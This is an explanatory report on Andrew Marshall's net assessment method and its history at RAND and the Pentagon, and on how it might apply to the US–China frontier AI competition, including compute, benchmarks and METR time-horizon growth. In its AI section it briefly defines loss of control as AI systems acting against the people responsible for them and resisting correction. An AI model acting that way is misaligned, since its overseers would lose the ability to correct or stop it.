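# Net assessment and long-term competition in artificial intelligence

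## What net assessment is and where it came from

Net assessment is a way of studying a long rivalry by comparing two or more competitors over many years to try to work out how the competition stands and where it is heading. Andrew Marshall (1921–2019), an American economist by training, developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force, and then practised it in government. From 1973 until he retired in January 2015, he directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small office that made these comparisons for the secretary of defense. Each study examines a balance, meaning how two sides compare in one area, such as nuclear weapons or land forces in Central Europe. During the Cold War the rival was nearly always the Soviet Union, but by the mid-1990s the office was also funding research on China. The Pentagon closed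 the office in March 2025 and restored it in reduced form that October.

*Measures of Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) reports that many people found net assessment so hard to grasp that they defined it as "what Andy Marshall does". Skypek's *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010) found no textbooks on the method, only a few articles by former practitioners, and many documents still classified; people learned the work as apprentices. But Marshall did write down what he meant, and declassified memoranda from 1972 and 1973 record the arguments he had to win.

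### RAND and the trouble with counting

Marshall joined RAND in 1949. His biographer Schutte (2015) argues in *Casting Net Assessment* that most of Marshall's formative ideas had emerged before he entered government, so this history begins at RAND.

Much of RAND's work in those years concerned the nuclear balance, which was simplest to describe by counting each side's weapons, such as bombers. In a 1966 RAND paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall argued that a country's military power can only be estimated in relation to some other country or alliance, and that equal numbers are a poor guide to who would win. His example was May 1940, when Germany routed French and British forces roughly equal to its own, although a count of men and equipment pointed to stalemate. Skypek credits new German ways of using tanks and troops, but cautions that the Germans, with fewer forces overall,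 had more in the sector where they broke through, and that the larger side has won most wars in history. Numbers therefore matter, but a national total doesn't show where the forces are or what their commanders mean to do with them.

A bad count was another danger. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, recounts how RAND analysts in the 1950s overrated the Soviet bomber threat. The Bison and Bear bombers' engines were so unreliable that few of the planes could have reached the United States. A handful of people in the intelligence agencies knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. The Pentagon officials who read RAND's studies had no reason to suspect that information was missing, and nobody was responsible for combining what different parts of the government knew.

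Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus, who had come from Air Force intelligence, drew on research into how large organisations behave, rather than treating the Soviet Union as one rational planner who chose each weapon to exploit an American weakness. Treating it that way is a form of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and decides as one's own side would. Research on organisations can explain why, as Bracken reports, Soviet design bureaus with political clout or famous engineers regularly took more of the defence budget than an efficient plan would have given them. An analyst who assumed that the resulting weapons followed a single plan would get Soviet strategy wrong.

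James Schlesinger, another RAND analyst, called the work of Loftus and Marshall, and the writing on organisations and anthropology they were all reading, "a revelation on the road to Damascus", according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). In the mid-1960s he travelled with Marshall to Harvard Business School to trade ideas with management scholars. Within a decade Schlesinger was secretary of defense, and he gave Marshall's method a permanent home.

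### From the White House to the Pentagon

The US government had tried something like it before. On 19 January 1953, the day before Dwight Eisenhower became president, the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, set up a small group to work out what a nuclear war with the Soviet Union would do to both countries. Under Eisenhower the group became the Net Evaluation Subcommittee and reported every year. After its January 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that such a war would cause almost total economic collapse and leave about 65 percent of the population needing medical care, most of them unable to get it. The group looked only at nuclear forces and seldom more than two years ahead. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under President Johnson, thought it duplicated other work and had the White House abolish it.

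By 1971 President Nixon was unhappy with the intelligence he was getting from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) on Soviet forces. Schlesinger reviewed the intelligence agencies for him that March and found serious faults in their analysis. In November Nixon created a Net Assessment Group on the NSC staff, under his national security adviser Henry Kissinger, and Marshall came from RAND to lead it.

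It took almost two years to get an order for a study. On 1 August 1972 Marshall's group sent up a draft that called for a comparison of how efficiently and effectively the American and Soviet military establishments worked. Melvin Laird, then secretary of defense, objected to having an interdepartmental committee do it and pointed out that no one yet had a well-understood method. Kissinger put the question off until after the November election. In March 1973 Marshall set out five options, including giving up and forming a committee to define net assessment. He expected little of value from such a committee and described it as "a ploy" to get the departments involved before the real studies began. Kissinger chose the committee. On 29 March, in *Program for National Net Assessment*, Kissinger (1973) ordered a paper on the definition, methods and procedures of net assessment, due by 15 May,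 with Marshall as chair.

Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was the only one to oppose the committee's report. He thought the idea was still ill-defined and that civilians should not be assessing military matters. Nixon approved the plan in June, and Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* established a standing committee to run the programme. On 1 September the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) commissioned the first assessment, on what it cost each country to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. According to Skypek, the study itself compared the two armies.

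By then Schlesinger had arrived at the Pentagon. Marshall had warned Kissinger in June that net assessment could become a dispute over departmental rights unless the secretary ran it from his immediate office, and Schlesinger had promised to do so. Marshall became director of net assessment in that office on 18 October 1973. The post had existed on paper since December 1971, but Marshall thought the earlier effort under Laird "never really produced anything". In late November the White House authorized the secretary of defense to commission assessments.

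The move gave Marshall a patron and forty years of continuity, but it also narrowed the expertise he could draw on. In *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, a review of a book of essays on the subject, Hoffman notes that an office at the NSC could have called on the whole government, especially its economists. He would still leave the office where it is, because NSC staff are always dealing with the latest crisis.

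### What the term means

Marshall gave his own definition in a memorandum, *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*, which Skypek dates to April 1973. A net assessment, he wrote, is "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. He meant the comparison to be very broad, covering doctrine, training, logistics, how well weapons were likely to work in different conditions, and even how each side designed and bought its equipment, since that affects what the equipment costs and how long it takes to arrive.

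The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), Directive 5111.11, later gave a shorter definition. It describes net assessment as "the comparative analysis of military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that govern the relative military strength of nations. The purpose of net assessment is to find problems and opportunities that senior defence officials ought to know about. The directive includes a broader range of factors than Marshall's memorandum, since it names politics and economics outright, but it limits the result to a judgment about the military strength of nations. The department reissued the directive in 2020.

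Neither definition quite conveys how the work differs from other analysis. Practitioners stress four things.

In a net assessment, the analyst studies both sides together. Bracken explains the word "net" by comparison with a company's accounts: net profit is what remains after subtracting costs from revenue, and a net assessment is what remains after setting one side's actions against the other's. It differs from an intelligence estimate because intelligence agencies study the rival and do not, as a rule, examine their own country's army. Hoffman asks for an equally hard look at American weaknesses, and Marshall told Kissinger in May 1973 that his studies would routinely cover US forces, programmes and policies. This is difficult because the armed services hold the data on their own failings and, as Skypek reports, are not always eager to give it to a civilian office.

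Net assessment takes a long view because important changes can be too slow to notice from one budget to the next. Skypek describes scenarios that run twenty to twenty-five years ahead. Bracken, writing in 2006, gave the example of China's missiles facing Taiwan, which had grown from almost none to more than 800 over the previous twenty years, though the change in any single year was small.

The analyst looks for asymmetries, which are lasting differences between competitors in resources, aims, habits or organisation that give one of them an advantage or a weakness. In Bracken's example, General Motors in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel, hired from the same labour markets and used the same technology as it did. Toyota and Nissan managed production and stock in a fundamentally different way, which a count of factories would not have shown, and over the next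 thirty years the American firms lost market share to them.

Last, net assessment produces a diagnosis. Marshall wanted each assessment to show whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what caused it. Deciding what to do about it was the secretary's job. The paper Nixon approved in 1973 made the same point. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, wanted a tighter definition of the mission but agreed with Marshall on this point.

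Net assessment grew up partly in reaction to systems analysis, McNamara's favoured tool in the 1960s. A systems analyst takes a goal, lists the ways of reaching it, and calculates which gives the most effect for the money. Marshall had used the technique at RAND and never wanted to abolish it, but he thought it incomplete because it reduced complicated problems to numbers. Bracken adds that optimisation works only on sharply defined problems, and most of the subjects that interested Marshall were not well defined at the start. Such studies also rarely allowed for bureaucratic behaviour on either side. For example, an analyst might correctly show that one bomber is cheaper per target than another. That result could still be a poor guide if the rival can counter the cheaper bomber at little cost, or if the rival's air defence command will spend heavily against any bomber. Marshall gave up a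 good deal of precision in his scenarios, war games and trend studies in order to account for rivals' responses and bureaucratic behaviour.

### How the office worked

ONA reported directly to the secretary and the deputy secretary of defense, so an assessment might have only two intended readers. The directive allowed the director to ask other parts of the department for information, and required the director to keep a library of past intelligence together with data on American forces. Much of the research came from outside. *Net Assessment*, Spevacek's overview for the US Agency for International Development, describes projects that drew on expertise the department neither had nor could develop itself.

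The influence of the assessments depended on who was secretary of defense. Barry Watts, a former staff member, told Skypek that they probably had their greatest effect under Harold Brown, in the Carter administration, and their least under his successor, Caspar Weinberger.

The contracts matter when reading the literature on net assessment because some of it was written by people with ties to the office. According to *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile essay in The National Interest, one think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, reportedly received almost $3 million a year from the office, about 40 percent of its budget. The essay links the think tank to Watts and to Andrew Krepinevich, another former member of Marshall's staff, who together wrote an admiring book about him. Bracken worked with net assessors for years, and Skypek relied on interviews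 with current and former staff. These writers are well informed about the method but sympathetic to it, and their claims are difficult to check because most of the assessments are secret.

### The competition over AI

This report uses four terms from artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train and run these models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on the definition used. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct the systems.

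The contest between the United States and China over frontier AI seems in some ways suited to Marshall's method. It is long, it has no obvious end, and the two countries bring different strengths to it. Observers are also prone to the errors that bothered him at RAND, such as counting chips and models as analysts once counted bombers, or treating Beijing as a single mind. In other ways the fit is poor. Private companies build most of the leading models, while the Pentagon's definition of net assessment is about the military strength of nations. A loss of control could harm both countries whichever of them caused it, and an analyst who subtracts one side's position from the other's tends to overlook dangers they share. The open questions are what an analyst can learn about this competition by Marshall's method and what that analyst would miss.

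## How an assessment is put together, and what to count

Marshall's office left no manual. Lopez Arellano (2017), in *Net Assessment*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, looked for a step-by-step explanation of how to perform a net assessment and found none. Bracken describes perspectives and working methods, and Skypek outlines the finished product but thinks the order of its parts doesn't matter. Still, the two accounts contain enough to put the work in a sensible order.

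### From a question to a diagnosis

The analyst begins by choosing a balance. Skypek sorts balances into geographical ones, such as the Middle East, and functional ones, such as air or nuclear forces. The choice determines much of what the analyst then studies. For a naval balance, this would include each side's shipbuilding, naval doctrine, and ability to maintain and deploy its ships. Bracken adds that net assessors prefer important questions that nobody has studied. At a Pentagon briefing he attended in the 1970s, Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute claimed that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days the week before, and that this was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it.

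Next the analyst decides what would count as doing well. *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966) explains why this is difficult. One force may do best in a short war and another in a long one. An analyst can multiply each force's performance in each contingency by how likely and how important that contingency is, and add up the results, but the weights are matters of judgment, so two people with the same data can prefer different forces. Marshall also doubted that military power is transitive. If country A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, A isn't necessarily stronger than C, because the outcome depends on where and how each pair would fight.

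The assessor then gathers long data series for both sides. Stephen Rosen, who once worked in Marshall's office, complained that much of the Pentagon's own information was imprecise or out of date, though Skypek reports that a good deal of what an assessor needs is public. The arithmetic can be simple. Bracken describes the first operations research study, a two-hour analysis in 1940 of fighter losses in the Battle of France, and credits it with London's decision to evacuate its army instead of reinforcing it.

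The analyst then looks for trends and asymmetries in the series. Skypek invents two neighbours, Green and Orange. Green buys combat aircraft for a decade but can't afford precision munitions for them. After a period of rapid growth it buys the munitions, and its position changes suddenly, though Orange is still stronger on land and at sea. Orange could not have foreseen the change by counting aircraft, so the analyst also reads Green's air doctrine to see whether its commanders are moving from defence to attack.

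Analysts test these findings with scenarios. In a basic war game, one team plays Red (the rival), another plays Blue (one's own side), and a Control team referees. Skypek values such games because they help the analyst see how each side views the other, which guards against mirror-imaging.

Skypek's outline ends with the main asymmetries, the opportunities, the effect of third countries and alliances, and the questions that need more work. Bracken also suggests making a habit of asking where the trends in one's own organisation will lead if nobody does anything.

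### Counting tanks in Central Europe

Probably no other military balance attracted as much public counting as the one in Central Europe between the land forces of NATO, the Western alliance, and those of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The best-known figure was the Pact's 2.4 to 1 advantage in main battle tanks. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, a study for RAND, Davis (1988) argued that many soldiers and much of Western Europe had concluded from numbers like this that defence without nuclear weapons was hopeless, so spending money on it looked pointless. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe until 1987, had added to this pessimism by saying that he would have to ask for authority to use nuclear weapons after a week or so of fighting.

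Davis thought the balance much less adverse than this, though he found some recent optimistic work "outrageously rosy". A month earlier, in *An Unfavorable Situation*, his RAND colleague Thomson (1988), who studied the same forces, had complained about people who declare the balance better than others think, a claim he said had no analytic content.

Analysts often disagreed because they were counting different things. Davis separates four balances: what each side puts in, such as money and troops; the equipment it has; how ready its forces are and how fast it can mobilise more; and how a war would probably turn out. NATO compared well with the Pact on money and troops, but the Pact was far ahead on tanks and other weapons. NATO's readiness and support were in many respects better, though the Pact probably had the more cohesive command.

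Marshall had called such tables of men and weapons an "evasion of the problem", since they omit geography, bases and supply. He preferred a method that some analysts had tried in Asia. They drew lines on a map through the places where the United States could keep a given number of units supplied, and did the same for China. The line where the two countries could support equal forces lay well inside the continent, even in difficult country near India's northern borders, where many people assumed that China had the advantage. Marshall also warned against adding together the forces of allies, because their training and support differ, and in a crisis their interests may too.

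Pentagon analysts had been trying to improve on raw counts since the 1960s. They scored each division's firepower as a fraction of a standard armoured division's, in units called armoured division equivalents. They plotted how many of these units each side could bring to the front on each day after mobilisation began. As a rule of thumb, NATO's chances looked reasonably good while the Pact's advantage across the whole theatre stayed below about 1.5 to 1, and worrying at 2 to 1.

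The reason is that an attacker can concentrate its forces. If 60 Pact divisions faced 40 NATO divisions spread evenly across eight sectors, the Pact could match NATO's five divisions in every sector and send its other 20 to two points of attack. At each of these it would have 15 divisions against five, the three-to-one advantage that soldiers traditionally thought an attacker needed. Davis puts the local advantage at between 2.8 and 3.5 to 1 for two or three attacks, though to reach those figures the Pact would have to thin its other sectors to below NATO's strength. All of this assumes that NATO fails to notice the build-up and shift its own forces in time.

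Weighted scores let analysts compare different kinds of divisions and follow the balance day by day, which tank counts did not allow. Davis thought the main lessons were sound, namely that NATO would gain from keeping its European reserves ready, storing equipment in Europe for American troops to collect on arrival, mobilising early, and bringing in the French soon.

The scores could also mislead. Enthusiasts claimed to prove that infantry divisions were useless because they cost too much per unit of firepower. Davis called the conclusion spurious, because in some parts of Europe light infantry would fight far better than its score implied and could be more useful than tanks. Other analysts added equations for attrition. In the best-known version, named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each side loses troops at a rate proportional to the size and effectiveness of the other, so a side's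 fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. Davis thought these refinements had begun to obscure more than they explained, since they had trouble representing manoeuvre, command or the point at which a unit breaks.

Several things that bear on the outcome of a war stayed outside the scores, or entered them only through someone's assumptions.

Logistics was one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*, the Pact had enough supplies near the front for 60 to 90 days of combat, while some NATO countries had only a few days' worth of critical items. But NATO had many more support troops for each fighting unit, including crews who could repair tanks near the battlefield. *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984), by the American political scientist Barry Posen, urged NATO to assess the balance carefully before spending more. Posen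 wanted these support troops to count in NATO's favour. Others, such as the analyst Steven Canby, thought NATO had too many of them, and comparing firepower scores doesn't show who was right.

Even a simple measure like days of supply depends on estimates that can change. People asked why, after years of Reagan's defence spending, NATO still couldn't fight for thirty days. Davis notes that this was partly because, as stocks grew, planners also greatly raised their estimates of how much ammunition a day of war would use.

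Training and warning time were even harder to assess. NATO rated its own low-readiness units as slow to mobilise, yet tended to assume that the Pact's equivalent units would mobilise well. Davis worried most about an attack after a short mobilisation, including one in which the Soviet Union first trained its troops intensively. Doctrine mattered too, because generals plan to avoid a fair fight, and a ratio for the whole theatre can't show where they would strike.

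In his 1988 article "Toward Better Net Assessment", Eliot Cohen, a former military assistant in Marshall's office, criticised how Posen, the political scientist John Mearsheimer and others assessed the balance. Skypek cites the article to show what goes wrong when analysts rely too heavily on the size and position of forces, and for the principle that military assessment can't be separated from politics. The criticism has force, because whether France fought, or how quickly governments agreed to mobilise, could matter more than several divisions. But the dispute was partly about how much of a war a simple model can represent, since Posen had already gone well beyond counting tanks. By Davis's account, he examined readiness and support, and distinguished between sectors of the front.

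Each side's own view of the balance was missing too. Marshall warned in 1982 that Soviet planners probably used different scenarios, objectives and measures of effectiveness from American planners, and so might reach quite different conclusions. If so, Moscow was deterred or tempted by the balance its own planners calculated. The Atlantic Council's *Security and Stability in Conventional Forces* treated American, NATO, European and Soviet perceptions separately, and was meant to be revised with Soviet views after discussion in Moscow. Perceptions can also be badly out of date. Bracken recalls that the journalist John Gunther wrote in October 1941 that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, only months before Japan showed otherwise.

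Davis's remedy was to run many simulated wars under different assumptions about warning, allies, strategy and the quality of troops. He credited Marshall as a major impetus behind this work. A seemingly small change in an assumption often changed the outcome drastically, and an improvement that was vital in one scenario was almost irrelevant in another. He concluded that there was no meaningful "best estimate" of how a war would go. But he could draw a tree of the ways NATO might lose, several of which had little to do with the quality of its forces in a battle of attrition, and ask how to block each one, which is much closer to a diagnosis than a tank ratio is.

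### RAND's version for a single technology

The forces compared in Central Europe already existed, but a technology's military use may be years away. *Net Technical Assessment* describes the procedure a RAND team used to examine 17 technology areas for the Pentagon between 2021 and 2022. The areas included artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, each with its own workshop.

*Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) rejects the idea that the country more advanced in a technology is the winner. An army usually answers a weapon with something else, such as missile defences against missiles or better security against cyberattacks, so the useful comparison is often between one country's technology and the other's counter to it. Marshall had made a similar complaint in 1966 about the "symmetry syndrome", in which a country buys bombers because its rival has bought them.

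Their procedure has three parts. In the first, specialists break a broad field into between three and a dozen technologies that could be ready within twenty years and would matter militarily. They describe how mature each one is, how fast it is improving and what is holding it back. The team then compares countries on four measures taken from patents and scientific papers:

- papers in the top 10 percent by citations for their year;
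- patents, adjusted for quality by the number of related filings;
- the number of organisations publishing or patenting in the field;
- the density of the network of researchers who write papers together.

Searching for "quantum" alone would return many papers unrelated to quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys, so specialists choose narrower terms, even if these miss some relevant papers. In the team's quantum example, 1,092 Chinese research units published in the field between 2016 and 2020, compared with 523 American ones, and 201 Chinese organisations held patents, compared with 59 American ones. China's network was also denser. But the most central organisation in the worldwide network for quantum communications was the University of Waterloo in Canada, a country that publishes less than China or the United States. These figures all exclude secret work.

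The second part is a day-long workshop of military officers, strategists, engineers and regional specialists. After a briefing on the technology, they consider three situations: ordinary competition between great powers, hostile acts short of war against an American partner, and major combat. The organisers choose these situations for their strategic importance, without asking whether they suit the technology. Participants propose specific uses and score each from 0 to 5 on military advantage and on how soon it could be in service. For advantage, 0 means irrelevant and 5 means it would fundamentally change how American forces operate. For timing, 2 means ten to twenty years and 5 means one or two years. Where the scores differ most, participants explain their reasoning and vote again. Any disagreement that remains is recorded as a finding.

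In the third part, intelligence agencies check the results against what they know of rivals' secret programmes, strategies and countermeasures, and the team revises its judgments.

Unlike a ranking, the procedure shows the intended use of a technology and how far experts disagree about it. But because each assessment covers one field, it can't show whether a laser would do a particular job better than a missile. The team also assumes that every country would rather lead in a technology at home than buy it abroad, and it judges each use by its value to the United States. It considers rivals' aims within its scenarios, but this is narrower than Marshall's idea of comparing both sides as wholes. The results also come from a one-day vote, which is only a survey of informed opinion.

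### What to count in the AI competition

An analyst of AI would first have to replace "who is ahead?" with a more definite question. One such question, close to the Pentagon's definition of net assessment, is whether either the United States or China could gain a military advantage from AI that the other could not offset. Another is whose economy will gain more from AI. Military use matters most for the first question, and business adoption for the second.

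Davis's four balances help sort the usual measures. Chips, electricity and researchers are inputs. Models correspond to equipment, whether they are closed or open-weight (available for anyone to download and run). Adoption by companies and armed forces resembles readiness. The fourth balance, the outcome of an actual contest, has no accepted measure.

The table shows the broad direction of each difference in autumn 2026, but not its size. For a full assessment, an analyst would replace each entry with several years of data, using one definition for both countries.

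| Measure | Where the two countries stand | What it helps to predict | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | American companies have more compute and design the leading chips; US export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy | How large a model a company can train, and how many users it can serve | A national total doesn't show how much compute goes into any one model, how efficiently engineers use it, or what firms rent abroad |
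| Electricity | China generates more than twice as much | How easily a country can power new data centres | Power may be scarce where companies want to build, and it is no substitute for chips |
| Researchers | Both have large numbers; many who work in American laboratories grew up and first studied in China | The capacity to find new methods | A headcount treats all researchers as equal, and they move between countries |
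| Best model scores | The strongest American models lead on most general tests | Performance on similar tasks | Scores bunch near the top of an old test, and depend on the settings and tools allowed |
| Lag in months | Chinese models generally follow American ones; estimates of the delay differ | How long an advantage in a particular skill may last | The answer depends on the test and on which dates the analyst compares |
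| Open-weight models | Chinese companies publish many of the strongest | Which models developers around the world will build on | Downloads are not the same as use, and American firms can use Chinese models too |
| Business adoption | No ranking commands agreement | Gains in productivity | Surveys can count an occasional user and a reorganised company alike |
| Military use | Mostly secret on both sides | Military advantage, if an analyst could observe it | Contracts and parades are visible; performance in the field is not |

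Some of these errors also appeared in assessments of the military balance in Central Europe. Publishers of AI rankings often combine many tests into one index, as Pentagon analysts combined many weapons into a division score. The index makes unlike models comparable, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a small, cheap model that suits a factory well can score very low, as infantry did. Marshall's doubt about transitivity also applies, because one model may beat another at programming and lose to it at operating a computer, so their order depends on the job.

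With chips, it is hard to decide whether to count allies' strengths together. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies machines essential to making them. Counting all of this as American strength assumes that every government involved will keep cooperating in a crisis.

The lag in months deserves particular suspicion because it sounds precise. The usual method is to take a new Chinese model's score and find the date when an American model first reached it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company releases a model scoring 50 in January and a Chinese company matches it in September. The lag is eight months. But if the American company had the model running internally the previous October, the lag is eleven months. If the analyst compares only open-weight models, and the first American one to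 score 50 appears in November, China is two months ahead. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is based on what the public can use, the second on what a laboratory can do, and the third on what developers can download and modify.

The test itself adds more uncertainty. When the best models all score close to full marks, the measured gap shrinks towards zero, even if one model is far better at harder work. Test makers then write new questions or correct faulty old ones, and scores from the two versions are no longer comparable. NATO's days of supply had a similar weakness, since planners changed the assumed rate of use while the stocks were growing. Questions can also leak into the models' training material, which raises scores without improving ability. An analyst can partly guard against these problems by running every model on the same version of a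 test, with the same tools and budget, and by reporting a range of lags for several skills.

The United States is ahead in compute and in the strongest models, while China has much more electricity and is strong in open-weight models. The evidence on researchers and business adoption is too uneven to rank the two countries, and outsiders know little about how well either country's armed forces use AI.

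How much each of these matters depends on the scenario, as it did for Davis. If larger training runs keep producing much better models, America's advantage in compute will matter a great deal. If progress slows, or cheaper models prove good enough for most work, then electricity, adoption and open-weight models will matter more, and China's position will look stronger. A war or blockade around Taiwan would interrupt the supply of new chips to American companies as well as Chinese ones. The chips already installed, and the chips each country could make at home, would then matter more than yearly purchases.

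For the United States, the problems to watch are the supply of power to data centres and dependence on chips made in Taiwan. Its opportunity is to put its extra compute to useful work while its lead lasts. China's main problem is access to advanced chips, and its opportunity is to spread models that others can adopt cheaply. The largest uncertainties are about things neither side publishes: the models companies keep to themselves, the compute Chinese firms can use abroad, and whether either army has learned to fight differently with AI.

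## Looking decades ahead at a technology that changes in months

The scenarios that Skypek describes run twenty years or more ahead, which was reasonable for most of what Marshall's office studied. A bomber or a submarine can serve for thirty years, so much of a country's future force already exists. Nearly everyone who will be twenty or older at the end of 2046 is alive now, which limits how many recruits an army can find. Economies usually grow by a few percent a year, and armies tend to keep their habits of training and command through several changes of equipment. An analyst could therefore project roughly what each side would bring to a war, though not how the war would end.

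The most capable AI model rarely keeps that position for a year, and an assessor projecting its successors has only a few years of measurements to work from.

### How fast the models improve

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results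 that a program can check.

Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period covered. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used a larger set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though in March METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

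Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Its scores are in points rather than hours, and some forecasters use them to extend METR's trend. A steady gain in points may reflect the same progress as a repeated doubling in hours, because neither scale has a natural unit.

METR's longest time-horizon measurements are its least reliable. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that its task set can't support measurements above 16 hours. The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by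 a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

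### The arithmetic of a lead

If horizons double every *d* months, a rival *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2 to the power *L/d*. If they double every four months, for example, a rival four months behind has a horizon half as long. The same formula gives the growth over any period of *L* months, and the table applies it to three of the estimates above.

| Doubling time | A four-month lag | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years | Growth in 20 years |
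|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.6 times | 17 times | 1.5 million times | 5 × 10²⁴ times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times | 33,000 times | 10¹⁸ times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 380 times | 2 × 10¹⁰ times |

Simple extrapolation is no guide to 2046. The fastest and slowest estimates differ by a factor of five over one year, which is manageable for an assessor, but by a factor of more than a hundred trillion over twenty years. Even at the rate in the middle row, twenty years would bring sixty doublings, and a 16-hour horizon would grow into a task that would take one person about nine quadrillion working years. The trend must therefore change before 2046, or the measure must stop being meaningful, and the present figures don't show when. METR chose an exponential curve because it fits the data well. It explains that a curve that eventually levels off looks much the same in its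 early part, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

The formula is more practical over short periods. A seven-month lag means a twofold gap in horizons if they double every seven months, and a 3.4-fold gap if they double every four. A rival that stays the same number of months behind while progress speeds up therefore falls further behind on this measure.

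A time horizon twice as long doesn't make a model twice as useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. An assessor can report that one country is some months behind, but has to look at particular jobs to find out what difference those months make.

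### When a lead is worth having

The military value of a lead depends on how long the rival takes to catch up, how long each side takes to start using a new model in its regular work, and how long the advantage must last to matter.

Suppose China matches an American model after six months. If both armies then need three years to put such a model to use, the American army gains the new capability six months before the Chinese army. If the Chinese army needs only two years, it gains the capability six months before the American army. The leader's head start in the field is the rival's catch-up time, plus the rival's absorption time (how long its army takes to put the model to use), minus the leader's own absorption time.

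A lead of a few months may be plenty of time to find flaws in a rival's software if the rival needs weeks to repair them, but it helps little in redesigning a fleet, because the rival will have the same model long before the first ship sails.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that an American lead of three to seven months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. It gives no data to support that timescale, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the lead would remain if both sides took equally long. A sounder argument is that a difference of a year or two in how quickly the armies learn can outweigh a difference of months between their models. Aaron Estes, a former defence official, made roughly this point to The Cipher Brief, saying that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys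 them faster.

The obstacles he lists to the Pentagon's use of AI are plausible: a lack of clean data, secure places to run the software and clear authority to use it, and old systems not designed for it. Some limits are also technical. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so a unit could not use them if an enemy cut its communications. The US Army is building AI that works without a connection, but the project is at an early stage. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, though according to the same account funding did not follow.

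Companies that build AI absorb it much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, 62 percent more than in September. The increase shows people changing how they work from one month to the next, though heavier use doesn't necessarily mean better results. An assessor who used a single absorption time for a whole country would misjudge both the laboratories and the army.

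Long absorption times also mean that armies field old models. Three years at a four-month doubling time is nine doublings, so a force that spends three years building its systems around one model ends up with a model far behind the best available. It can avoid much of this lag if its engineers can replace the model without rebuilding the systems around it.

### Slow variables and fast ones

Marshall's method still suits the parts of the competition that change slowly. A company needs years to build and equip an advanced chip plant. A long power line can take a decade if landowners and regulators object to it. A country that wants more AI researchers in 2040 has to start with children who are in school now or attract people from elsewhere. The Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead, and its purchasing rules usually remain in place after the officials who promised to reform them have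 left.

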